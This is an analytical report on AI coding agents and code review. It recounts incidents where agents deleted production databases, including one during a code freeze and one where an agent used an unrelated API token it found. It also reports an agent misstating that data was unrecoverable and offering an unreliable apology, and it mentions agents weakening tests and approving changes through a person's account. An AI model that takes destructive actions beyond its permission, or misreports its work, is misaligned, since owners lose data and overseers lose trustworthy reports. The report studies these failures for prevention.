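In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing the coding agent from Replit, a platform where people build software by describing it. The project was under a code freeze, which meant nobody was allowed to change the live system, but Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a production database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

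Operations staff enforce a freeze by refusing releases. Lemkin's freeze seems to have consisted of instructions to the agent, and nothing blocked a command that broke them. He was running an experiment, so the agent had not replaced a DBA, but a DBA would probably have prevented the deletion much earlier by keeping the production password away from a development tool. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded with much the same measure, an automatic separation of development and production databases.

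The agent told Lemkin that a rollback couldn't recover the data, but he recovered it himself. The Stack dismissed the affair as a social media storm because Replit had backups. The agent also wrote an apology saying it had panicked. Such confessions are poor evidence about causes, because a language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what caused the action.

*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (Grigorev, 2026) describes a deletion on 26 February 2026 step by step. Alexey Grigorev runs an online course platform and managed its servers with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure to match a written description. Terraform keeps a state file listing what it has already created.

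1. Grigorev switched to a new computer and left the state file on the old one. When his agent, Claude Code, ran Terraform, the tool had no record of the existing servers and began creating everything again.
2. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. Meanwhile he copied the old state file to the new computer. The agent put it in place of the current one, and he didn't notice.
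4. The agent wrote that it would run Terraform's destroy command, because this was cleaner than deleting the duplicates individually. Terraform's list now included the production system, so the command deleted that too, along with a database holding two and a half years of students' work.

Such a command would normally have needed an operations engineer's approval. Grigorev had filled that role himself, and he writes that delegating these commands "removed the last safety layer". He was still watching, however, and let the command run after reading the agent's reason and finding it logical. A second person would very likely have spotted the production database if they had read the list of resources, but might well have agreed too if they had read only the agent's explanation.

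The agent had also advised Grigorev to keep his new website's infrastructure separate from the course platform's, as a good reviewer would have, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He now reads every plan and runs every destructive command himself. He also has a script that restores the latest backup each night and checks that the database answers a query.

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, its founder, Crane, recounts that a coding agent from the company Cursor was working in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. The agent found an API token in a file unrelated to its task. An API token lets programs give commands to a service, and the agent used this one to delete a storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's systems. The volume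 held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

The PocketOS deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026. Crane's post refers to 23 April as the day before the incident and to customers arriving for their cars "this morning", a Saturday. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) calls Sunday the day after the incident, which would put it on Saturday, the day Crane published his post. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (OECD, 2026) is dated 27 April, when the news was spreading.

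Accounts of the damage differ because Crane wrote his post before the recovery, when the newest backup he could reach was three months old. The OECD entry still lists significant data loss, but Railway restored the data that Sunday, within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. Railway's Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable, and that the company also keeps disaster copies at another site.

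Crane calls PocketOS a small business and mentions no DBA. The agent submitted nothing for approval, so a DBA could have helped only beforehand, by restricting the token and keeping a backup elsewhere. The separate backup was needed because, as Railway's documentation warned, "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could delete volumes. He says that Railway offered no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab says that it did, but concedes that the process for creating one didn't make the right choice obvious.

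Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but only if they made it on the website. The same deletion through the API, the interface for programs, took effect at once. Railway has since extended the delay to the API, which gives its customers roughly the protection that GitHub gets from renaming a table days before deleting it.

In all three cases the owner got the data back from a copy he didn't know about or believed was gone. None of the owners had arranged a reliable way to recover it.

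### Amazon's two disputed cases

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending, failed for 13 hours in one region, in mainland China. According to GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment".

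Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any other tool or by hand. It also said no customer had asked about the interruption. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. The Financial Times also reported another AI-related outage. Amazon said it was "entirely false" that this one had affected AWS, and later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company.

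The two accounts of the Cost Explorer case are compatible, because Amazon disputes the cause but does not deny in its statements that Kiro carried out the change. In Reason's terms, the deletion was the active failure and the excessive permission was the latent one. A person with the same role could have deleted the environment, as Amazon says, but an engineer repairing a live service would probably not choose to, so the same permission may be more dangerous when an agent has it.

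Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests that the engineer's access hadn't required it. A colleague who had to approve the deletion of a live environment would probably have objected. The new rule may not provide that check, because a review of who gets access doesn't necessarily cover what they do with it. The Stack also noted that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer.

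Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the dispute that followed. The Financial Times saw an internal document that listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Somebody deleted the phrase before the meeting Amazon had prepared the document for. The newspaper also reported a new rule that senior engineers must approve AI-assisted changes. CNBC obtained a note in which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, admitted that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the website.

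Amazon replied that none of the recent incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing any new approval requirement for engineers who work with AI tools.

Some of this disagreement is about scope. Amazon's denial covers a few outages within one week, while the deleted phrase described a trend over months. "GenAI-assisted changes" could include an engineer acting on an AI tool's advice, which Amazon accepts happened once. "Controlled friction" could also mean extra checks on all critical changes, whoever writes them. The reports about the sign-off rule can't be reconciled this way. Outsiders can't tell whether the deletion corrected a mistake or hid an embarrassment. Amazon sells coding agents, so it has a reason to prefer the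 first explanation, but only Amazon has seen the full incident records.

In the wiki incident, a reviewer who ran the affected system and knew that the page was out of date could have caught the error. Amazon hasn't said whether such a person reviewed the change. A reviewer who relied on the same wiki would have repeated the mistake. Amazon also says that its systems let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have. A staged rollout could have limited the damage regardless of where the advice came from.

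### Lost checks and checks that never existed

| Case | Whose approval would have covered the action | Whether the organisation had that check | Whether it would have worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Operations staff enforcing the freeze | No, this was one man's experiment | Yes, if they had withheld production access |
| Cost Explorer, December 2025 | A colleague or operations staff | Apparently not mandatory until afterwards | Probably |
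| Grigorev, February 2026 | An operations engineer | Only Grigorev himself, who had delegated it | Probably, if the engineer read the list of resources |
| Amazon retail, March 2026 | Someone who ran the affected system | Unknown | Only if that person didn't rely on the same wiki |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | A DBA | No sign of one | Not at the moment of deletion, though earlier work on tokens and backups could have |

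None of these accounts describes a company that dismissed a DBA or dropped a review step and then had an accident that the DBA or the review would have prevented. Grigorev's account comes closest because he used to do the check himself, but he never had a second person approving his work.

Of the organisations involved, only Amazon is large enough to have lost many specialists. Roytburg reports that it cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026), an anonymous Amazon engineer said that people were relying on AI so heavily that they had stopped reviewing code. This is one person's impression, and nobody has publicly linked any of the outages to a reviewer who left or stopped reading the code.

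At a small firm, it is fair to compare the agent with a developer who has the same password and no supervisor. A developer can also destroy a database, as a GitLab engineer did in 2017. But a developer whose credential failed in staging would more likely have asked Crane for another than searched unrelated files for one. If so, PocketOS lost the developer's habit of stopping to ask, which a job description would not have listed as a check.

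The remedy depends on whether the company ever had an approver. A company that removed an approval step can look up what the approver used to refuse and decide who will refuse it now. A firm that never had an approver has no such record and may not be able to afford a database administrator, but it can still get much of the protection cheaply by limiting what each access token can do, delaying deletions and keeping a backup in a separate account.

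### Large outages without agents

Ordinary automation has caused far more disruption than any of these agents. On 19 October 2025, DynamoDB, an Amazon database service that many other services depend on, became unreachable in Amazon's Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to programs that update DNS records, which translate a service's name into network addresses.

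One of these programs checked that its list of addresses was current, then fell far behind in applying it. Meanwhile, another copy applied a newer list and began deleting outdated ones. The slow program then overwrote the new addresses with its old list, and the cleanup deleted that list while it was in use. This left DynamoDB's entry empty, and engineers had to repair it because the automation couldn't. Other services were affected until the following afternoon, about 14 and a half hours after the failure began.

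No AI agent was involved in the AWS incident, and according to AWS, the records change too often for a person to approve each update. The programs had a check, but its result was out of date by the time the slow program acted on it. An agent can make the same mistake if it reads the structure of the customer table at the start of a long session and runs a migration an hour later.

On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service failed for almost a day. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reproduces the company's preliminary report. In July, Microsoft had installed a fix on the gateway servers that carry most of this traffic. The fix passed laboratory tests on machines with fewer processor cores and ran in production for more than three months without trouble. It then locked up the larger servers under heavy load, after an unrelated fault had taken out nearly 14% of capacity and Teams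 traffic had moved to the same gateway. Automatic failover sent the traffic to healthy servers, which locked up as well. More than 80% of the servers stopped responding in under two hours. Microsoft's usual tools for reversing a change didn't help, because the faulty change was months old.

Microsoft said that the outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*. In that statement, two days before the preliminary report, Microsoft blamed a network capacity upgrade, so its explanation changed as its review went on. Outsiders can't check the denial, but a latent failure of this kind can happen without an AI agent.

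Other failures in the same week led to speculation about AI. A router problem at the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs US air traffic control, led to more than 12,000 cancelled flights, and United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase also had technical faults. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, reports that the US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, ruled out cyberattacks and pointed to the much larger number of security patches organisations were installing. AI models have found thousands of vulnerabilities, so administrators have less time to prepare each patch. AI could therefore have contributed to an outage even if people wrote, approved and installed every change.

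Experts interviewed in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) disagreed about what caused the outages. Liz Fong-Jones of the monitoring company Honeycomb called them a decades-old kind of cascading failure, unrelated to writing or releasing code with AI. The safety researcher David Woods said organisations were cutting out cross-checks and tests. His explanation fits the theory of drift, but the article does not report how many checks the affected organisations had removed.

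"AI-related outage" is too broad a category for judging a handover because AI can be linked to an outage in so many ways. The category can include an agent that deletes a server, a person who follows bad advice from an AI tool, a hurried patch for a bug that AI found, or even a lack of capacity. *GitHub outage disrupts developers worldwide in latest setback for Microsoft coding platform* (Bishop, 2026) describes an outage of more than three hours at GitHub, where demand from AI coding tools had exceeded what the company had planned for. A DBA's approval would have been relevant to the deleted server and perhaps to the bad advice, but hardly to GitHub's shortage of capacity.

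### What the statistics measure

Surveys and company data cover many more teams than the published accidents do. DORA's 2025 survey linked AI adoption to less stable releases. DORA measures stability by the change failure rate and, since 2024, by the rework rate, which RedMonk (2025) describes as the share of a team's releases that were unplanned responses to a problem in production. According to Google Cloud, the survey also found that teams benefited from AI if they could change their part of a system independently and got fast feedback, while teams with tightly coupled systems and slow processes saw little or no benefit.

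The link between AI adoption and instability is the best general evidence that adoption can strain a team's checks, but it is a correlation. The survey doesn't compare teams that dropped an approval step with similar teams that kept it, so it can't show how much of the instability a DBA or reviewer would have prevented.

Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports a more dramatic figure, a 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request, from data on 22,000 developers. Faros sells software that measures engineering teams. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), a blog post, attributes what appears to be the same figure to DORA's 2026 report on the financial return from AI, so a reader who sees both may mistake them for independent results.

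The blog post also says that monthly incidents rose by nearly 60%. If the same teams had 1.6 times as many incidents and 3.4 times as many incidents per pull request, their number of pull requests must have fallen by about 53%. Yet both sources report that teams got more done. Pull requests in Faros's data grew 51% larger, but that isn't enough to offset such a fall. The two figures most likely come from different groups of teams or different ways of averaging. Until someone explains the difference, an assessor shouldn't conclude that each change has become three times as dangerous.

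In the blog post's financial model, the change failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after adoption. The effect of this increase depends on the number of releases. A team with 100 releases a month would go from five failures to six, or to 12 if AI also doubled its releases.

Other vendors count problems in code before release. Nolan cites a CodeRabbit analysis of 470 open-source pull requests, in which AI-written code had about 1.7 times as many issues as human-written code. Nolan also cites research by the security firm Apiiro, in which developers using AI introduced roughly ten times as many security issues. Both companies have a commercial interest in such findings. The figures suggest that reviewers have more to catch, but they don't measure how much reviewers miss. A count per developer can also rise because each developer produces more code.

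Vendors also commission surveys that ask companies whether AI-generated code has ever caused them an outage. A "yes" counts the same for a company with one outage in 50,000 releases as for one with ten in 100. Large companies are more likely to say yes because they release more. Respondents also have to decide for themselves which outages AI caused. At Amazon, the first version of an internal document and the public statement gave different impressions of AI's part in the retail outages.

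### Missing denominators

It is impossible to tell from the five accidents how often agents cause such harm, because nobody has published how many agents hold production passwords, how many commands they run, or matching figures for people. Suppose agents and people do similar work at a company, and 40% of its outages follow changes drafted by agents. If agents draft 40% of all changes, they are no more dangerous per change than people, even though the company could list many outages that involved AI. If they draft only 10%, they are six times as dangerous per change.

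Publicity also distorts the sample. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, while The Stack notes that AWS publishes a full report on only about one incident a year. Successful checks seldom make the news. David Loker of CodeRabbit told Nolan about code from an AI assistant that looked valid but relied on false assumptions about the company's systems. CodeRabbit didn't release the code, which would have crashed its production database.

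The number of outage complaints can be a misleading measure of how often services fail. Walker reports that Downdetector, which collects complaints from users, received nearly 6 million US reports in the week to 16 November 2026, the most in a year. Yet the preceding 30 days had only three major outages, compared with a typical five. The number of complaints depends mainly on how many people use the services that fail, and Microsoft's email service alone has about 450 million users.

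A company can count its own agents' changes and failures, but it needs a long record to estimate the risk of rare disasters. To be 95% confident that fewer than one change in 5,000 destroys data, a team must make about 15,000 changes without data loss, assuming every change carries the same risk. This takes nearly a year and a half at 40 changes each working day, and more than eleven years at five a day.

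## Whether people still check changes that agents write

Suppose 10 reviewers at a company handle 50 pull requests a week and spend 30 minutes on each, which takes each reviewer 2.5 hours a week. Then agents start writing most of the code, and the company has 155 pull requests a week (3.1 times as many) but only 15 reviewers (1.5 times as many). If each reviewer still spends 2.5 hours a week, they have about 14.5 minutes for each pull request. To keep spending 30 minutes, each would need more than five hours a week.

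The hours are invented, but the two multipliers come from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed a company for 28 months. The company's median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines. A reviewer with 14.5 minutes for 61 lines has to read about 3.6 times as fast as one with 30 minutes for 35 lines.

### A company ordered to double its output

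In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told its developers to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A study of the company covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new repositories, so the researchers treat its results as an upper bound for the industry.

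Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The order had little immediate effect. Output rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI and kept growing as they used it more. Developers chose when to start, so AI's exact contribution is uncertain, but the main estimate is an increase of about 1.5 times.

Much of the reviewing moved to automation:

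| Share of pull requests | Before the increase | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

These percentages don't reflect the growth in volume. For every 100 pull requests before the increase, there were about 310 at the end. The number with a written human comment therefore rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many without comment.

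Reviewers did not treat agents' code more lightly than other code. Pull requests labelled as AI-authored were just as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month. They received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to finish after the first human review. But review became lighter across the whole company, where about 90% of pull requests eventually carried the label.

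In 2025, the time within which 90% of merged pull requests were finished rose to about 66 hours, then fell in 2026. For those that received a written human comment, it peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the increase. He and colleagues conclude that the company coped by sending fewer changes through careful review, not by making that review faster. Late in the study, it also began approving some changes automatically.

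### What reverts can reveal

The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. It should have risen if the lost reviews had been stopping many bad changes. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in everyday quality, and it gives some support to Monperrus's view that an agent's approval is enough for most changes.

A revert happens only if someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change rather than repair the fault. If the online shop's new code sends some Polish customers English emails, a developer will probably submit a small fix as a new pull request. At the company, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, while pull requests of all kinds grew 1.8 times. The researchers had no issue tracker records, so they can't tell whether the additional fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

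The researchers checked whether authors had to repair their own AI-written code. Within seven days of merging an AI-authored pull request, authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug-fix pull request in the same repository than after merging other pull requests. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open one for a new feature, so they seem to have been busier generally. This test misses repairs by colleagues and any fault that surfaces after the two weeks the researchers examined.

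Reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times, so the company had more bad changes to undo even though they made up a smaller share of all changes. Reverts are least useful for measuring the most serious mistakes, such as deleting customer data, because a revert can't undo them.

### Habituation or justified trust

Reviewers may also check changes less carefully because of habituation, the decline in scrutiny after many uneventful approvals. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for this in public GitHub projects. They examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents between January and July 2025, and compared each person's early reviews with their later ones.

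Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The remaining reviews were comments that neither approved the change nor requested revisions. Comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of reviewers' records to 0.79 in the last. Reviews came a median of 13.5 hours after the pull request opened, up from 3.9 hours. Yu and colleagues think this reflects a growing backlog, though the data don't show when reviewers started reading.

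The reviewers were becoming more lenient towards agents in particular. In January they approved agents' pull requests less often than people's (30.7% against 37.8%). By June they approved agents' work about 10 percentage points more often.

The researchers favour habituation as the explanation because reviewers whose approval rates rose also tended to comment less. That is weak evidence, because a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to comment on. They acknowledge that they had no measure of the code's quality, and without one the same approval rate can mean very different things:

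| Per 100 changes | Defective | Caught | Approved | Defective changes approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 30 | 20 | 80 | 10 |
| Later, if the code improves | 15 | 10 | 90 | 5 |
| Later, if scrutiny declines | 30 | 10 | 90 | 20 |

In this invented example, the approval rate rises from 80% to 90% whether the agent improves or the reviewer checks less carefully. In the first case, the reviewer still catches two-thirds of the defects and is right to approve more changes. In the second, twice as many defective changes get through as before.

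Approval rates followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which counts against the idea that the agents simply got better during the year. But some reviewers also give the agent its tasks, so the code they review may improve with their experience, as they learn to write clearer instructions or work out which tasks to keep for themselves.

In *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (September 2026), Yu, Liu and Zhang returned to the same reviews and checked the wording of 10,104 comments for signs of habituation. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but the comments stayed about the same length and did not decline on any of the four measures used: variety of vocabulary, information content of the words, references to specific code, and suggestions for action.

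The reanalysis also found a rise in approvals, but the average increase was only a quarter of the standard deviation of the reviewers' individual changes, and 28% of reviewers became less approving. Changes in approval rates tended to come before changes in how often comments referred to specific code, so a team that waits for comments to become vague would probably notice habituation too late, if at all. Because the two studies share data and some authors, the second does not independently confirm the first.

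### Why studies of review disagree

By contrast, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon found that human review of agents' pull requests became more common across 2,860 public GitHub projects (*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, 2026). In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had received no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12%, close to the steady rate of about 14% for pull requests written by people.

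This contradicts the habituation studies less directly than it seems to. Their data end in July 2025, near the start of the decline that Agarwal and colleagues observed. Whether a pull request is reviewed is also a separate measurement from how closely it is read, and a project can start reviewing every pull request from an agent while each reviewer reads less closely. However, at the company that ordered its developers to double their output, the share of pull requests without human review rose from 11% to 32%. Those developers had a target to meet, whereas volunteers who maintain a public project can leave a pull request waiting.

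Projects that merged some changes unreviewed seem to have chosen which ones partly by risk. They skipped human review for 69% of agents' changes to tests and 41% of their refactorings, which restructure code without changing what it does, but for only 25% of their bug fixes. Unreviewed changes to tests are riskier than they look, because an agent that weakens a test to make it pass also removes a check on every later change.

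Agarwal and colleagues also recorded who took part in each review. The next table shows averages over the whole period, with every project weighted equally, so its share of unreviewed changes is higher than the February 2026 figure.

| People who reviewed the merged pull request | Written by agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
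| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Somebody other than the author took part in 48% of pull requests written by people. Whether independent review is much rarer or much more common for agents' pull requests depends on how one classifies the person who invoked the agent. If the agent is a tool, that person is the author and is checking their own work, so only about 25% of agents' pull requests had an independent reviewer. If the agent is the author, the person who invoked it counts as an independent reviewer, and the figure rises to about 66%.

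Neither count suits every kind of error. A developer who asks an agent to add a language column to the customer table can notice that the agent forgot customers without a stated language. She is unlikely to notice that the billing system already stores the language, because she didn't know that when she made the request. Her review is a fairly independent check on the agent's coding but not on her own instructions, so an assessor should use the stricter count for a change to the customer table.

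The measured share of unreviewed changes depends just as much on which projects are studied. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 pull requests written by agents on GitHub. In projects where they could also examine pull requests written by people, 29% of agents' pull requests and 35% of people's had no recorded review. A person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's.

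But in those projects, about a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. Someone who writes such an instruction was present but may not have evaluated the code. Duma and colleagues also counted remarks such as "thanks" and "lgtm" as human review, so even the other three-quarters of comments overstate how much people evaluated the code.

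### A theory of how review weakens

Agarwal and colleagues' figures could support opposite conclusions, so they looked for explanations in blog posts, articles and Reddit threads. They collected 38,709 of these and used language models to label the claims in a sample of 3,100. They then built, largely by hand, a causal theory from these labels with 26 factors and 67 relationships between them.

According to the theory, agents produce more code, so reviewers have more to read and read it less deeply, and some lose motivation. Agents' code tends to look polished, which makes reviewers less careful, while scepticism makes them more careful. Reviewers often can't find out why the code is written the way it is, because no person formed the intention behind it.

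Shallow review makes later review harder. Reviewers who skim don't learn how the system works, which adds to the team's comprehension debt (the parts of the system that work but that nobody on the team understands). They are then worse at judging the next change. Automated review can interrupt this cycle by taking over routine checks, or speed it up by giving people a reason to stop reading.

According to the theory, a review rule that sends only risky changes to a person can shorten waiting times, while one that requires a person to check every change lengthens them. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the reviewers' expertise and how the team organises its work, rather than AI, determine whether review improves or deteriorates.

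The theory describes what practitioners believe, and the researchers did not test it. Some of the documents come from companies that sell review tools, and language models may have written others. But the theory identifies what a study of review should measure. A short review could come from an expert who knows the code or from an exhausted colleague, and researchers can't tell which from review times alone.

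### Plausible code and automation bias

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The researchers arranged for the agent to deliver correct code, code that failed visibly, or code with a silent defect that passed the automated checks. Participants readily recognised the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident.

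Many of these participants checked the code, but some ran general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others misread evidence of it. A reviewer of the shop's emails might similarly run all the tests and see them pass without trying a customer who has no stated language. In earlier interviews with 12 other people, Dissanayake and colleagues heard that users often recognised their lapses only after something went wrong, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor measure of how well they checked.

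Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Objecting to a change in code review also takes extra effort, because a reviewer can approve a pull request with one click but has to explain an objection and read the next version.

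Professional reviewers can also let an automated review direct their attention. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers reviewed programs, sometimes starting with a language model's review. When they had one, they concentrated on the parts of the code it mentioned. They found more minor problems than developers working alone, but did not find a larger number of serious ones. Today's models are much stronger than those of 2024, but a better review could direct attention at least as strongly, because reviewers would have more reason to trust it.

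Telling reviewers that AI wrote the code may not help much. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labelled as written by a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect. More complex code, however, made developers more likely to accept incorrect revisions, even though complex changes need closer checking because they have more places where errors can go unnoticed.

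*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined pull requests that agents wrote and people accepted or rejected without comment. About 37% of them made the code more complex and 3% made it simpler, but the change in complexity did not influence whether people accepted them.

Reviewers' accounts of their own standards are more reassuring. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, and 61% said they require more evidence before approving AI-written code than human-written code. If they still had doubts after review, 44% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a colleague's. But these answers describe intentions, and reviewers in the habituation study came to approve agents' work more readily than people's, although they were a different group and worked a year earlier. What reviewers catch is therefore better evidence of how well a team reviews code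 than how strict they believe they are.

### Signs that approval has become nominal

An approval is nominal when it satisfies the rule but nobody has judged the change. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes how this can happen. Manji is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London financial technology startup with three engineers, and ran many agent sessions through a personal GitHub account.

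Between 3 and 16 October 2026, the team merged 263 changes into its main code, excluding automatic dependency updates. Each had passed the required test and had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them (27%), the only valid approval was one that an agent session had submitted from Manji's account. Sometimes the agent was passing on Manji's decision and sometimes it had decided by itself. Neither GitHub's records nor Manji's own show which, so the number of the 71 that a person had judged cannot be determined.

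The two other engineers also worked with agents. One said that review agents read the code, ran the tests and drafted the review, while the engineer checked the agents' findings and decided whether to approve. That check does not cover problems the agents overlooked. On 14 October, one engineer approved eight related pull requests within ten minutes, each with a review of 459 to 870 characters. Because agents now draft such text, a long comment no longer proves that a person read the code. Studies that count comments from human accounts may therefore overstate how much people review.

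Both engineers said that review was useful when they tested a change against something outside it. One ran a new test five times and it failed three times, although the automated run had passed. Reapproving an unchanged pull request after a routine update took almost no effort and added little. The same engineer also approved two changes on condition that somebody fix a misleading figure first. GitHub recorded these as ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix. A reviewer with a condition should request changes instead, because GitHub does not enforce conditions written in an approval.

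An assessor can look for similar signs in a team's records and in conversations with reviewers. Each sign could also have a harmless explanation, so the table includes a possible way to tell whether that explanation applies.

| Sign | Harmless explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Approval comes sooner than anyone could read the change | The reviewer followed the work from the start | Whether the reviewer can explain the change without asking an agent |
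| One reviewer approves dozens of changes in a row | The changes were good | A second person's reading of a few of them |
| Review time stays the same as changes get larger | The added lines are simple or repetitive | Time spent on the largest and most complex changes |
| Comments only repeat what tests or review agents reported | The reviewer confirmed those findings | What the reviewer ran or looked up outside the pull request |
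| People's comments are mostly instructions to the agent | They assessed the code elsewhere | Whether a person's objection ever changed the design |
| The only reviewer is the person who invoked the agent | The change is easy to reverse | Who reviews migrations and changes to payments |
| The team merges changes before meeting a reviewer's conditions | Somebody is handling the condition separately | Whether each condition has an owner and a date |
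| Nobody can say who decided to approve | An agent passed on a person's decision | Whether agents can use an account whose approval counts |

Teams can use seeded defects to determine whether scrutiny has declined, which approval rates can't show. Suppose a team plants 40 realistic errors in agents' pull requests in spring and 40 of similar difficulty in autumn, and before release removes any that reviewers missed. If reviewers catch 28 the first time and 16 the second, they are checking less well, even if reverts haven't increased. If they catch 28 both times while approving more of the agents' ordinary work, the agents' code has probably improved.

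## Whether a second agent can replace the human reviewer

At the company that ordered its developers to double their output, agents came to review most pull requests, and a growing share got no human review. Monperrus, a software engineering researcher at KTH in Stockholm, thinks companies should go further and stop requiring human review for most changes.

### The case for ending mandatory human review

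Monperrus argues that agents can now meet every goal of code review at lower cost. An agent can read the whole file, its history and its tests, while a person usually reads only the changed lines. It can also write a fix, run the tests, and review changes equally closely at any hour. It can spread knowledge by explaining any change to whoever asks. Using agents would also save much of the time developers spend reviewing and shorten the wait for a review.

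He also rejects the usual compromise of having agents write the code and a person approve all of it. In his view, people reading hundreds of lines of plausible code struggle to find subtle errors, so they approve it if it looks right and the tests pass. As agents write more, the review queue grows and people check less. He would have an independent agent review each change and call in a person when the agent is uncertain or the change crosses a set risk threshold.

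He keeps human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable, and any change whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has been given.

The point about volume is strong. In the invented example of a company with 155 pull requests a week, 15 reviewers had a total of 37.5 hours to review them. If only a tenth of the changes needed a person, reviewers would have almost two and a half hours for each. People may check well when they have few changes and enough time, so it isn't contradictory to rely on human review for the most dangerous changes while holding that it gives no real assurance at full volume.

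The claim about quality had less support when Monperrus made it. He ran no new experiment, and much of his evidence comes from tests in which an agent repairs a fault that someone has already described, whereas a reviewer has to notice faults without being given a description.

### How many defects current agents find

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested review agents against bugs that people had found in GitHub projects. Claude Opus 5's top five findings covered 79.6% of the bugs people caught before the merge and 64.2% of those found afterwards. The overall detection rate rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 in February to 71.9% with Opus 5 in July.

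Suppose a company's reviewers catch 50 of every 100 bugs. At these rates, the agent alone would catch about 72, including 32 that the reviewers miss, but it would miss 10 that they catch. Using both would catch about 82. Replacing the reviewers would let fewer bugs through overall, but whether the company should do it depends on how much damage the 10 bugs that only the reviewers catch would do. The agents also did worse on large industry repositories, which most resemble the systems of companies that have specialists to replace.

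*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) tested agents on 265 changes that had introduced security flaws. Grok 4.6 found 78.1% of the flaws and Claude Opus 5.5 found 74.0%. Opus 5.5 took about 1.4 minutes and $0.44 per change, which supports Monperrus on cost. It missed 69 flaws but still reported other findings for all but six of those changes, so a long list of findings is not evidence that the agent found the security flaw.

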